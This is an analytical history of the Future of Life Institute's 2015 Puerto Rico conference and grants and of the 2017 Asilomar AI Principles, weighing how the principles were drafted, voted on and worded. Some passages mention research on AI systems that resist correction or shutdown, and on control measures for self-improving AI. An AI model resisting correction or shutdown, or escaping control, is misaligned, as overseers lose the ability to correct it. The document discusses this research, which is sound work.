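The largest grant, about $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for research on AI policy. One of the smaller grants, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, a project on forecasting AI. This was enough to fund a part-time researcher for a year, according to *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015).

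Several of the technical projects turned the four headings into specific research. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI and a member of its 2009 panel, proposed to study how a learning system can detect that it is failing in a situation its designers never anticipated. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI planned simple mathematical models of machines that would not resist their programmers' attempts to correct errors in their goals. Another researcher wanted to let a system act on a prediction of what a human supervisor would decide. The system would not have to ask the supervisor every time, but it could do harm whenever it predicted wrongly. Other winners studied the economic effects of AI and human control over weapons.

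FLI told finalists that proposals with smaller budgets had a better chance. GiveWell suspected that this advice, the long application forms and the modest grants drove away some strong teams. It thought this might partly explain why the winning projects included so little deep learning, the method behind most of the field's recent progress.

### How much the meeting changed

Belfield calls Puerto Rico a landmark, though his own centre at Cambridge helped to organise it. GiveWell's praise is more useful because GiveWell was deciding where to put its money. It noted that the conference was organised quickly and led to a decisive result, and it saw the competition as the first explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

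Musk also explained his gift by saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and added that he agreed with them. The common-knowledge mechanism thus influenced a donor, even though the letter had committed the researchers to little. But Musk made the remark in a statement promoting his gift, and he had been an adviser to the Cambridge centre before the announcement. He might well have given money to the cause without the letter, though perhaps not to an academic competition.

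Open Philanthropy reviewed the results two years later. By FLI's count, the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organised or attended 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) lists four projects that its staff thought particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine more that they judged promising and unlikely to have happened without the competition.

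They were less sure about the rest. Eight grants had gone to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and these recipients would quite likely have done similar work anyway. The staff had also become more worried that some researchers were describing their existing work as safety research to win funding. These were rough impressions, and one of the two main assessors had helped FLI run the competition.

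The same review contains rare evidence of an effect beyond the grants. Open Philanthropy understood that an official of the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for wording similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. The publicity may also have contributed to a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the American military research agency, but Open Philanthropy had no specific evidence of a link.

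New research centres are harder to attribute to the Puerto Rico conference. The Oxford and Cambridge centre clearly depended on the grant. FLI also helped fund the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell launched at Berkeley in 2016, but the largest contribution mentioned in *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* is $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Musk and Sutskever, both guests in Puerto Rico, were among the founders of OpenAI in December 2015, but they could have met and agreed on the project elsewhere.

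### Causes that were already at work

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a machine with a slightly wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. In the best-known illustration, a factory system told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole Earth into paperclips. In an essay for the science website Edge, Russell credited Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with explaining the problem. Musk and Bill Gates both endorsed the book. When Bostrom's institute received its share of the grant money, the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) linked the institute's growth to the book and did not mention the Puerto Rico conference.

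Progress in AI had also changed minds. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for his talk in Puerto Rico, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Selman is a good witness because he had co-written the sceptical report. The shift he described had taken place before the conference began.

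The funding also had origins before the conference. Tallinn was already supporting MIRI, Bostrom's institute and other groups. Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority in March 2015, two months after the conference, but it had already been investigating global catastrophic risks.

These causes explain the change in opinion better than the three-day conference in Puerto Rico does. But they do not explain why donors funded an open academic competition in 2015, whose winners included computer scientists, economists and lawyers, instead of giving more to the institutes they already supported. The conference is a strong explanation for that choice, because it brought Musk together with researchers whose reputations reassured him, and FLI had a research agenda ready for him to fund.

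## Who met at Asilomar in 2017 and how the principles were chosen

FLI held Beneficial AI 2017 from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. At its Puerto Rico conference two years earlier, FLI had given its guests a letter to sign. This time it asked a larger group to help write the text, and the conference ended with a list of 23 principles.

### The workshop and the conference

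FLI began with a two-day workshop for its 2015 grant winners. Their talks, listed in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), covered verification, control, governance and the training of new safety researchers. Panels discussed wider questions, such as whether an AI system would improve itself quickly, slowly or not at all. A "red team" of five, including Dario Amodei of OpenAI and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, considered what could go wrong with human-level AI.

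One group of grant winners worked on value learning, which means getting a machine to work out what people want without programmers having to write it down. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, explained the leading approach, inverse reinforcement learning, on his blog Slate Star Codex. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers choose a goal, such as hitting a target, and reward the system until its behaviour achieves that goal. Inverse reinforcement learning has the system infer the goal from behaviour it observes. For example, a system that sees someone's darts keep landing near one spot infers that the spot is the target. Human values are harder to infer because people often fail to live by them, so a system that watched a man trying to give up smoking might conclude that he wanted to smoke.

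Alexander also heard about a proposal to leave an AI system unsure of its goal, so that it treats a reward only as evidence of what people want. If someone tries to switch it off, the system can infer that this person may understand the goal better than it does, which gives it less reason to resist. The technical guests thought this was possible, but only if researchers rethought reinforcement learning from the ground up.

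The conference began with a reception on Thursday evening and ended with lunch on Sunday, with five half-day sessions in between. On Friday morning speakers reviewed progress in AI, economics and law since the Puerto Rico conference. That afternoon economists, engineers and executives discussed how to automate work without depriving people of income or purpose, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman talked about what makes people happy. Saturday morning's session covered whether, when and how anyone would create human-level AI, with talks by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ray Kurzweil of Google and Yann LeCun of Facebook. For the afternoon session on superintelligence, FLI assembled a panel of nine, including Hassabis, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. On Sunday morning lawyers, campaigners, officials and philosophers discussed law, policy and ethics.

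The confidentiality rules were much the same as in Puerto Rico, but most speakers let FLI publish their recordings, so anyone can watch nearly all the talks and panels. The programme has no recordings of the small groups that debated the principles, so the evidence about those groups comes from FLI and from guests' later accounts.

Seven people sat on the scientific organising committee. Russell, Peter Norvig, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman had served on the committee for Puerto Rico. The other three were the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the computer scientist Francesca Rossi and FLI's president, Max Tegmark. All seven were academics or worked in research at large technology companies.

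The sponsors were Musk, Jaan Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, Open Philanthropy, and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Four of the five were already funding work on AI risk, and all five attended or sent staff. Musk and Tallinn spoke in the session on superintelligence.

### Who was in the room

The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) contains biographies of 149 people. The conference programme, which names 51 speakers and panellists excluding the workshop, better shows whom the organisers wanted the others to hear. The table sorts these 51 people by their first listed affiliation.

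| Main affiliation | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| University | 22 | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
| Company | 16 | Eric Schmidt (Google), Guru Banavar (IBM) |
| OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory | 2 | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei |
| Other non-profit | 7 | Anthony Romero (American Civil Liberties Union), Steve Goose (Human Rights Watch) |
| Government or United Nations | 2 | Jason Matheny (the American intelligence agencies' research arm), Irakli Beridze (the UN's crime and justice research institute) |
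| Independent | 2 | Sam Harris (writer), Matt Scherer (lawyer) |

Sorting by first affiliation puts LeCun under Facebook, although he was also a professor at New York University. Half of the 16 company speakers worked for Google or its subsidiary DeepMind. Of the 51, 38 worked in the United States, nine in Britain, three in continental Europe and one in Canada.

Several guests now run rival AI companies. Hassabis still leads DeepMind, Altman leads OpenAI, and Amodei runs Anthropic. Musk founded xAI, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, started Safe Superintelligence. In January 2017 four of these five were founders or staff of OpenAI, so it was easier for them to agree that laboratories should cooperate on safety than it would be later.

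The guests also included Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, then at Google. Later that year they founded the AI Now Institute, a research centre known for its criticism of the technology industry. Crawford, whose research covered discrimination by systems already in use, spoke on Sunday's panel on AI and law. Whittaker was not on the programme. Sunday morning covered fairness in algorithms along with treaties, legal systems and machine ethics, whereas human-level AI and superintelligence took up the whole of Saturday.

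Andrew Ng of Baidu was the only person in the booklet with a Chinese employer, and he was also an adjunct professor at Stanford University. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo was the only one from an Asian university. Nobody listed a Russian, Indian, African or Latin American main employer, though the Brazilian-trained philosopher Claudia Passos-Ferreira was visiting New York.

Some guests noticed the gap. Alexander wrote that political scientists at the conference worried about a race between two teams equally close to superintelligence, because both would be tempted to skip safety testing if finishing first brought an enormous advantage. Some of the Americans and Europeans present had good connections in their own governments but realised they had few among Chinese and Russian AI researchers. Alexander asked readers of his blog to put him in touch with some. That October, the organisers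 of the University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo* observed that most groups working on safe and beneficial AI were still Western, mainly from English-speaking countries.

The wider public was also missing, with the arguable exceptions of the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Alexander, who had protested that he was unqualified to attend. No truck drivers or trade union officials were there. Friday's panel on the economy consisted of two academics and two technology executives. According to Alexander, many guests were optimistic about teaching unemployed truck drivers to write software. He wanted to ask how that would work when so many American pupils fail algebra, but the panel had moved on before he found the statistic.

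*A Critical Analysis of the Asilomar AI Principles* (Garbowski, 2017) describes the signatories as representatives of high-tech firms and leading scholars of transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. This is too narrow for the people who debated the text at Asilomar. It fits Kurzweil and perhaps Bostrom, but many of the academics were conventional computer scientists, and others were economists, lawyers and arms control specialists. They were still a small and fairly uniform part of humanity, though some of the principles are written on behalf of all of it.

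### From a long list to 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute describes the drafting in five steps.

1. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of opinions about how people should manage it.
2. They merged overlapping items and simplified the rest into a first set of principles.
3. They surveyed the guests before the conference, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the list substantially.
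4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list. They proposed several new principles, reworded others and in some cases produced competing versions of the same one.
5. FLI surveyed all the guests on every version of every principle and kept those with at least 90% support.

The guests thus had more influence on the wording than those in Puerto Rico had on their letter, but the organisers controlled the starting point by deciding which reports to read and how to condense them. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, approved of this method. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he compared the principles to a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Stanford University, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House had already published ideas, and he thought the field needed someone to consolidate them more than it needed another list written from scratch.

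The comparison is generous. A meta-analysis follows stated rules for choosing studies and weighing them, and FLI's account gives no such rules.

The groups had little time to discuss the principles. The timetable had two breakout sessions of two hours each, and Alexander remembers debating the principles over lunch. A group that spent all four hours on the 23 final principles would have had about ten minutes for each, with no time for the rejected drafts.

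Lin also told Gizmodo that the guests were trying to set standards for a field with "no cohesive identity", a difficulty that more time might not have solved. Lawyers and doctors have compulsory training, licences and professional codes, but anyone who can write a program can work on AI. FLI wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision, but Lin doubted that such a community existed.

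### What 90% support means

FLI applied the threshold to each principle separately, so the result does not reveal how many guests accepted the whole list.

If 100 guests vote and each of the 23 principles gets exactly 90 votes, the number of guests who accept the whole list could be anywhere from 0 to 90. If the same ten people reject everything, the other 90 accept the whole list. But the 230 rejections could also be spread evenly, so that every guest rejects two or three principles.

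If each principle had the minimum 90% support and each person's view of one principle were independent of their view of the others, about 9% of people (0.9 to the power of 23) would accept all 23. Real opinions are not independent. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will probably dislike several of the principles about it, and such clustering leaves more people who accept everything. Support may also have been well above the minimum. With 97% support for each principle, about 50% would accept the whole list if views were independent, and at least 31% would accept it however the objections were distributed. FLI's account gives the threshold but not the votes, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly everyone.

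FLI's account also does not give the number of rejected drafts, which would help show how much the guests agreed. If 23 out of 25 candidates had passed, that would suggest broad agreement, while 23 out of 100 would suggest that the guests disagreed about most of the candidates and that FLI published the exceptions.

If all 149 people listed in the booklet voted, 15 of them could have kept a principle off the list. Google and DeepMind had 18 people there. FLI, MIRI, CSER and Bostrom's institute at Oxford had 24 between them, counting founders as well as staff. Either group could have blocked any principle by voting together. There is no sign that they did, and Google's 18, who included Whittaker, would have been hard to unite. Even without coordination, a principle would have failed if 15 members of either group had opposed it.

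The rule therefore favours general wording. Suppose 95 of 100 guests agree that developers should test AI systems for safety. Someone proposes requiring an outside inspector to do the testing, and 15 of the 95, mostly from companies, object. Someone else proposes that developers test their own systems, and 20 who distrust companies object. The two specific versions fail with 80 and 75 votes. The general version passes with 95, although everyone knows that the guests mainly disagree about who should do the testing.

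People who want a specific rule could vote against a vague one for being too weak, but few have much reason to, because the vague one does them no harm and may be useful later. Lin's comment on the Asilomar principle about safety was "Who can object to the safety one?" He signed the list although he thought that "beneficial", the most important word in it, meant different things to different people. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with a principle against assuming upper limits on what AI will be able to do, but it bothered him because it seemed to him to imply that superhuman AI was imminent. A survey that counts supporters would record Weld the same way as an enthusiast.

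A later conference at Asilomar chose its principles very differently. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 experts met there in April 2026, and that the organisers' secretariat adopted the principles "on the basis of deliberations". A secretariat can keep a specific principle that a fifth of the participants dislike, but its decision doesn't show that the experts agreed, whereas FLI could claim 90% agreement on each of its principles.

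### Two accounts of the debate

Soon after the conference, its organisers at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that it had given them "a palpable sense of shared mission", a passage preserved in the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The current version of their account of the drafting is less enthusiastic and describes the aim as finding out what vision the AI community shared, "should it exist". That account is dated 18 January 2017, but FLI must have revised it later, because it describes the principles as having become one of the most influential sets of their kind.

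Alexander called most of the principles "generic platitudes" and compared the guests to people in a sensory deprivation tank, who hallucinate because they have so little to look at. Friends at other tables told him that some guests rolled their eyes and others became deeply invested. At his own table, a Harvard professor explained the moral idea behind each proposal and led the group to what seemed, in hindsight, the obviously correct answer. His girlfriend said that other tables had nearly come to blows.

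His mockery of the text is more credible because he shared FLI's concern about existential risk, thanked the institute warmly and judged the conference a great success. However, his evidence about the other tables is second-hand, and he wrote a month after the event.

The two accounts are compatible. FLI also says that the groups produced rival versions of some principles, which they would have had no reason to do if everyone had agreed. The guests could easily have argued heatedly at the tables and then voted almost unanimously in the survey, if the survey removed the sentences they had argued about. The 90% figure is then good evidence that the guests could accept these 23 sentences, but much weaker evidence that they agreed about AI.

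Alexander also thought the conference mattered because it was partly a "coming-out party" for AI safety research. FLI offered prominent researchers several days on respectable subjects such as unemployment and biased algorithms, with an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle. Guests who feared ridicule could tell colleagues they had come for the economics. At the conference, they heard eminent people call for an end to the taboo on safety research and the audience applaud. The applause helped create the appearance of agreement that Alexander noticed.

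The timetable mostly supports him, but he understates how much time FLI gave the subject. Human-level AI also took up Saturday morning, so the two topics filled two of the five sessions, and the workshop before the conference was largely about safety.

Lin enjoyed the company most. He met people he had known only online or by reputation, and by April he said the conference had led to new ideas and ways to collaborate, though he was still hoping for projects and funding. Conn, who interviewed guests for FLI, said most of them had named the people and conversations as the highlight.

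### The signatures

Signing was separate from the survey. After FLI published the list, anyone could sign it online, whether or not they had been at Asilomar. A signature covered all 23 principles.

More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by 31 January 2017, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) newsletter two days later mentioned "thousands". FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) includes an older, undated total of 3,542 signatories, made up of 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people. The counter above that total stood at 5,720 in April 2026.

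About a third of the signatories in the older total were researchers in the field. The rest are evidence of public interest, but not of what the AI community believed. The totals also don't measure how acceptable a text is. FLI's even vaguer 2015 letter attracted more signatures than the principles, but so did its far more contentious 2023 letter. That letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and 31,810 people signed it.

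## What the 23 Asilomar principles settled and what they left open

The Future of Life Institute publishes the 23 principles in three groups, with five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. A short preamble assumes that AI development will continue and says it will offer "amazing opportunities" if the principles guide it.

Among the research principles, principle 1 makes "beneficial intelligence" the goal of the field. Principle 2 says that whoever invests in AI should also fund research on keeping it beneficial, with examples ranging from protecting systems against hackers to deciding what legal and ethical status an AI system should have. The other three research principles call for exchange between researchers and policymakers, a culture of trust, and cooperation on safety.

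The ethics and values group mostly covers problems that existing systems already posed or soon would, and some of its principles are fairly definite. Under principle 8, an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. A court that relied on a sentencing program whose manufacturer kept its workings secret would clearly violate this principle. Other principles in the group leave room for exceptions. AI systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible", and the use of personal data must not "unreasonably" curtail liberty.

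The longer-term principles are the most abstract, though they deal with the largest stakes. They also contain the clearest change since FLI's 2015 open letter, which did not mention superintelligence or extinction. Principle 21 refers to "catastrophic or existential risks" and principle 23 to superintelligence. Two years after the Puerto Rico conference, researchers were willing to endorse these terms in a list that also covered privacy and court procedure.

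Seven of the principles bear most directly on the later debate about safety.

| Principle | What it rules out | Words that carry the disagreement | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, Race Avoidance | Getting ahead by skimping on safety | "safety standards" | Teams developing AI |
| 10, Value Alignment | Highly autonomous systems whose goals nobody can vouch for | "human values" | Not stated, presumably designers |
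| 18, AI Arms Race | A race in lethal autonomous weapons | "arms race" | Not stated, presumably states |
| 19, Capability Caution | Plans that rely on AI never reaching some level of ability | "strong assumptions" | "We" |
| 21, Risks | Making less effort than the expected harm warrants | "commensurate" | Not stated |
| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Running self-improving or self-replicating systems with lax precautions | "strict" | Not stated |
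| 23, Common Good | Superintelligence built for one state or organisation | "widely shared" | Not stated |

### Races between companies and between armies

Principle 5 is headed "Race Avoidance", but its text covers only cooperation between teams to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". Two companies that tested every model to the same standard could still race as fast as they liked. The heading gives people who think the race itself is dangerous a reason to sign, while the text is narrow enough for an executive who intends to win the race to sign too. The principle also presupposes a standard, and a team that writes its own can set it low enough to meet without cutting corners.

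Principle 18 is against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons but not against the weapons themselves. So both a pacifist and a general who believes that his country's lead will discourage others from competing can accept it.

Two signatories gave the Future of Life Institute different reasons for supporting this principle. Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, did not want his work to harm people or help anyone start a war. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said that the arms race had already begun and would upset the world order. He was particularly worried about "stupid AI", meaning weapons that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. Better AI would resolve that worry, but it would also increase Ermon's concern about how his work might be used.

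Only governments can stop an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and the principle sets no task or deadline for them. In September 2026, ministers and United Nations officials at a New York forum that FLI co-sponsored were still calling on states to begin negotiating a binding agreement on these weapons.

### Whose values count

Under principle 10, designers should build highly autonomous systems so that people can be sure the systems' goals and behaviour will match human values for as long as they run. Read literally, this is very demanding, but the researchers who praised it were thinking of different problems. Anca Dragan of Berkeley feared that robots would optimise whatever people told them to, though she did not expect them to revolt. She thought people therefore had to take care to describe the world they actually wanted. Francesca Rossi, who had helped to organise the conference,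 wanted the principle to cover systems that advise human decision-makers as well, so that these people could be sure the systems shared their values.

Suppose a landlord uses an AI system to set rents. Dragan's worry is that the landlord tells it to maximise income and it empties the building by charging too much. Rossi's worry is that the landlord cannot tell whether the system is pursuing his aims. An engineer could solve both problems and leave the tenants worse off, because the system would then serve the landlord's values effectively.

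Within weeks of the conference, Bill Hibbard (2017) objected in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that people have conflicting interests and disagree about abstract values, and he asked how anyone was to balance them. Hibbard writes on AI safety and ethics and had been a guest in Puerto Rico. Principle 11 narrows the range of values a little by listing dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity, but these can also conflict, for instance when a community's customs restrict its members' freedom.

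Principle 23 raises the same difficulty on a larger scale by requiring that superintelligence be developed only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for the benefit of all humanity. *AI for the Common Good?!* (2018) compares it with principles 14 and 15 and notes that they describe the beneficiaries differently. AI should benefit "as many people as possible" under principle 14 and "all of humanity" under principle 15. If the best available policy made seven billion people richer and one billion poorer, it would satisfy principle 14 and arguably violate the other two. None of the three principles provides a way to settle conflicts between ideals.

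It is also unclear how widely people must share an ideal for it to count. Nearly everyone agrees that killing innocent people is wrong, but that would not help much in deciding how a superintelligent system should distribute land or medicine. Ideals detailed enough to decide such questions tend to have fewer supporters.

People with opposite plans can therefore accept principle 23. Someone who opposes ever building superintelligence may sign because she expects the conditions never to be met, while the head of a company may sign because he believes his company already meets them by working for everyone's benefit. In 2025, FLI itself called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.

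### How much to worry

Under principle 19, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there is no consensus. Dan Weld accepted the principle with misgivings but thought worrying about superhuman AI distracted from nearer and probably larger problems. He was much more concerned about unemployment, and about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill Americans, than about a system deciding by itself to kill people.

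Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took the same sentence as a reason to plan for the worst case. Cryptographers routinely design codes on the assumption that the attacker is as capable as possible, so that the codes are still secure if the real attacker is less capable. Yampolskiy wanted safety researchers likewise to assume that AI would become "maximally capable".

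Yampolskiy thought that people would be in great shape if they assumed AI capabilities had no upper limit and turned out to be wrong. This is true only if preparation takes little money and attention. Weld wanted to spend the money and attention on other things, such as guaranteed health care and a basic income, so for him preparing for something that never happens would be a real loss. Their dispute is mostly about priorities, which principle 19 does not cover. Yampolskiy also goes further than the principle requires, since a person can decline to assume a limit without assuming that there is none.

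Principle 21 does deal with priorities. Risks must receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact usually means the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

People can sign principle 21 in good faith and still disagree widely about how much society should spend on AI risk. Suppose two people agree that an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, and that society should spend $1,000 for every expected death. A sceptic who puts the probability at one in a million calculates 8,000 expected deaths and a budget of $8 million, slightly more than FLI's grant programme of 2015. A pessimist who puts it at one in ten calculates 800 million expected deaths and a budget of $800 billion, 100,000 times as much. Someone who puts the probability at zero, and would spend nothing, could also sign in good faith.

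People who agree on the probability of a catastrophe could still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it. Anyone who counts the generations that would never be born will estimate a much larger loss. Expected impact also measures only how big a problem is, while the case for spending money depends on how far the money would reduce it. Someone who thinks that nothing useful can be done until researchers know what advanced AI will look like may accept a high probability of catastrophe and still favour a small budget.

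The principles also leave open when planning should begin. Under Principle 20, people should manage "advanced" AI with "commensurate care and resources". Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who signed the list, expected profound change before AI became advanced and wanted planning to begin earlier.

### Agreement without shared reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, described how the parties to a legal controversy can agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on basic principles. Three judges might order a factory to compensate an injured worker, one because she thinks it fair, another because he wants factories to be safer, and the third because an earlier court did the same. When the parties disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein thought this kept societies stable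 and let people who disagree show one another respect.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) applies Sunstein's idea to making AI systems behave as people want, and describes how such agreements grow. Lawyers form a low-level principle that accounts for particular judgments, then apply it to a new case by analogy. The results become precedent as society accepts them.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who study AI governance, argue for using incompletely theorized agreements in AI policy. They were concerned about a loose division between people working on present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those working on the long-term risks of much more capable systems. In their view, both groups exaggerate their disagreement and lose influence as a result, because policymakers pay more attention to experts who present a united front. They point to the scientists who opposed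 anti-ballistic missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists agreed on concrete policy goals, kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences.

The method suits cases where a disagreement will not end soon but a practical problem is urgent. One example is setting norms for publishing AI research. One group may want caution because criminals could use a new model for fraud, and another because open publication could eventually spread far more dangerous systems. Both can support the same review before publication.

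People support at least one Asilomar principle for different reasons. Yoshua Bengio favours principle 15, on shared prosperity, partly for safety, because he thinks people are more likely to misuse AI in violent and unequal societies. Others favour it because they consider equality just. A government could design a tax that satisfies both groups without deciding which reason is right.

Most of the contested principles are a different kind of agreement, however. Sunstein's judges move from the abstract to the particular, whereas FLI's 90% rule pushed the wording the other way. Sunstein's later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), covers this kind too. People who write constitutions agree on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" while disagreeing about much else. But a country with a constitution usually has courts to decide whether such a phrase protects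 a pamphlet the police have seized, while nobody has the job of deciding whether a company's safety budget is "commensurate".

Stix and Maas warned that a careless agreement may settle on a vague principle, such as that developers should ensure responsible development, instead of a policy, such as certifying products that pass specified tests. They regarded this as the worst of both worlds, since people stop discussing their differences and still have no plan of action. They also warned that such an agreement can break down without warning, because nobody has worked out how far it extends.

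The sceptic and the pessimist can both endorse principle 21, but if they had to approve a budget together, the principle would give them no way to choose a figure between $8 million and $800 billion.

FLI can reply that it never meant the list to settle such matters. It published the principles to start a discussion, and its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists interviews with 15 researchers and articles such as "Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?" Vague wording was sensible in 2017, because no committee had to approve a budget for controlling superintelligence and a sentence that both sides could sign made the subject easier to discuss. But the same wording may be of little help when decisions have to be made later.

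### Principle 22 and AI that does AI research

Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" when their quality or number could start "rapidly increasing". Recursive self-improvement is the process behind the intelligence explosion that the AAAI panel had doubted in 2009. It is less hypothetical now than it was in 2017, when a guest who thought it impossible lost nothing by agreeing to strict measures for it.

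By 2026, AI systems were doing a good deal of AI development work. In June of that year, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. By the company's own figures, the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025.

It is debatable whether principle 22 applies to Claude. Anthropic could argue that Claude is a general-purpose model, so nobody "designed" it to improve itself. A critic could cite *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), according to which recursive improvement can happen through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, without any one program rewriting its own code. On this view, the relevant system is the laboratory, which its managers design to produce better models.

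The same paper also gives the company a good defence. Improvement is recursive when the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next, and a growing share of work done by AI does not by itself show that this is happening. Improving one component also does not necessarily make the system better at research in general. According to the paper, it is uncertain whether AI systems can carry on such a process with little human direction, because they still have trouble with long and complex tasks. However, principle 22 covers systems that "could" lead to rapid improvement, so it applies even when that outcome is uncertain.

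Readers can infer little about speed from the 80% figure. Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of the time needed to develop a new model, and that AI does four-fifths of this coding instantly. This would cut the total time by 32%, making development about one and a half times as fast. That is a large gain, but it happens only once. Whether development keeps accelerating depends on the rest of the work, such as choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. Before outsiders could judge whether quality was "rapidly increasing", a laboratory would have to publish how long each stage takes for successive models, and the outsiders would still need to agree on what counts as rapid.

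Some cases are less ambiguous than Claude. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) cites a Wired article about a startup that is "all in" on recursive self-improvement. If that is the company's stated purpose, it can hardly deny that it designs systems to self-improve. The argument is then about the word "strict".

People inside the AI laboratories disagree about whether present precautions are adequate. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* cites a TechCrunch report of September 2026 about an Anthropic researcher who resigned and warned against self-improving AI. In July of that year, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary,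 according to Fortune (2026).

If strict control includes the ability to slow the whole field down, this statement is evidence that nobody has such control yet, since people seldom ask for help building something they already have. It is weaker evidence about any one company, which might control its own systems well but be unable to slow its competitors.

Nobody can therefore say with authority whether laboratories are following principle 22. A laboratory can claim that the principle does not apply to its models, or that it does apply and the laboratory's measures are strict. A critic can reject both claims without misreading the principle. In 1975, the biologists set one of their limits at ten litres of culture, which an inspector could measure. A comparable rule for AI might let an outside inspector halt training whenever AI systems had done more than half the research on the new model.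 People would still argue about how to measure that share, but the threshold itself would be clear.

It is also unclear whom the principle binds. In 2018 FLI named Demis Hassabis among the signatories. He was already running DeepMind when he signed, which makes him the clearest case of a laboratory leader who publicly accepted principle 22. Garbowski names Ray Kurzweil and Elon Musk, then a backer of OpenAI, among the signatories. But people signed as individuals, so Hassabis's signature did not commit DeepMind, and Musk's did not commit OpenAI or xAI, which did not yet exist.

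By 2023, 1,797 AI researchers and 3,923 other people had signed the principles, according to a State of California resolution supporting them, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023). The total of 5,720 matches FLI's counter in April 2026, so either nobody signed during the years when self-improvement became a practical question, or FLI had stopped counting.

### What the list leaves out

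The principles contain no means of enforcement, such as inspectors, deadlines, reporting duties or penalties. Garbowski considered them a good starting point but insufficient without strict regulation. He wanted legal codes backed by effective supervision, and independent institutions to monitor how the rules affected the industry.

He also objected that the list leaves terms such as "beneficial" and "common good" undefined and rests on no stated system of values. He thought three questions should have come first: what a human being is, what intelligence is, and whether human flourishing depends on the amount of intelligence. He suspected that the right values might be closer to objective truth than to a democratic consensus on "widely shared ethical ideals".

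Regulators can write rules without first answering these questions. Philosophers have debated them for centuries, and Garbowski admits that a unified approach may be impossible. The biologists at the first Asilomar conference wrote usable laboratory rules without defining life. Garbowski's demand for precise terms is much stronger for words like "strict" and "commensurate", which people could define without resolving metaphysical questions.

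The list also leaves open whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. Principle 23 sets conditions for building it, and a reader may conclude that nobody can meet them. But the preamble and principle 1 assume that researchers will go on creating more capable systems, so the list as a whole leans towards building superintelligence.

The principles also leave open who decides. Under principle 16, "humans" should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI systems, but those humans could be a company's board or a parliament. A board that delegated thousands of hiring decisions to an AI system would satisfy the principle even if every applicant objected.

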